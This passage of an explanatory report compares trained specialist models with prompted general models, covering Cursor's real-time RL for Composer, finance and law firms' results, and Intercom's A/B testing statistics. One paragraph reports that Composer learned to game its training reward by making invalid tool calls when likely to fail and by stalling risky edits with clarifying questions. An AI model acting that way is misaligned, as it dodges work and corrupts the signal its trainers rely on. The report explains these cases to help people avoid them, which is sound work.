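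*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards for training its Composer model and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, which compare versions on separate groups of users, this training made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The tests compared versions of the same model, so they show that further training helped but not how the trained model compares with a prompted general model.

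The training also taught Composer some unwanted behaviour. At first, the researchers discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. The researchers corrected the rewards in both cases. A company that trains a billing agent on customer ratings would need to watch for similar behaviour.

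Which model a service uses can also depend on who owns the service. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and Cursor (2026) presented the newly released Grok 4.6 as an early result of their joint work. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the Cursor product became Grok Build on November 30.

### Reports from finance and law

Bridgewater, an investment firm, trained a model to filter information for its investors, using the firm's own labels, which recorded investors' judgements about what mattered. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* reports that the model beat all the frontier models tested, at a fraction of their cost. This result agrees with the head-to-head tests, in which trained models did best on narrow tasks with plenty of labels.

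Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, chose a broader approach. Its *Thomson Technical Report* describes a general-purpose model with extra emphasis on professional work, and claims only that the model is competitive with recent frontier models.

Other firms report large gains from general models. Hebbia, which makes AI software for financial research, found that accuracy on questions about financial documents rose by about 20% in relative terms with Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. OpenAI reports that agents from Model ML, a finance company, completed every test of a PowerPoint workflow with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both reports come from the companies that sell the models, and neither compares them with a specialist model trained for the same work.

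### Why a control group matters

Comparing Fin's resolution rates over time can overstate the effect of training. Apex's rate of 73.1% was two points higher than that of the best general models tested at the time, but 22 points higher than the 51% average Anthropic had reported a year earlier, in 2025, when it presented Fin as a success for Claude. Fin's average had already reached about 67% by the time Intercom announced Apex, and Reid attributed most of Fin's improvement since its launch to the systems around the main model, such as document search and ranking.

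A control group removes this problem if the company randomly assigns conversations to the two models during the same period. Intercom says it tests every model this way before adopting it. To isolate the effect of training, it would also have to compare Apex with its base model when the base model has the best available prompt. Reid said the team always tries a well-prompted model without fine-tuning on real customers first, but the published Apex figures leave out that comparison. They also don't show how much work went into the prompts for GPT-5.4 and Claude.

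Even in a good experiment, Fin's resolution count may overstate how many issues it solves. Fin counts an issue as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for a person, but customers explicitly confirm a solution only 30% to 40% as often. Some of the others may have given up. Intercom therefore checks that confirmed resolutions don't fall when the total rises.

Failed projects are also less likely to become public. Intercom's early fine-tuning tests are known because Reid mentioned them in an interview about a later success. Taken together, company announcements and model sellers' stories about their customers will therefore make training look more reliable than it is.

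Few companies have enough traffic to repeat Intercom's tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 71% to 73% at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs about 7,900 conversations in each group. At two million conversations a week, Fin would collect enough for both groups in under two hours. A company with 1,000 requests a month would need about 16 months, by which time both models would probably be out of date. It would do better to run the same few hundred past requests through both systems and have an expert compare the answers, although this can't show whether real users would wait for those answers.
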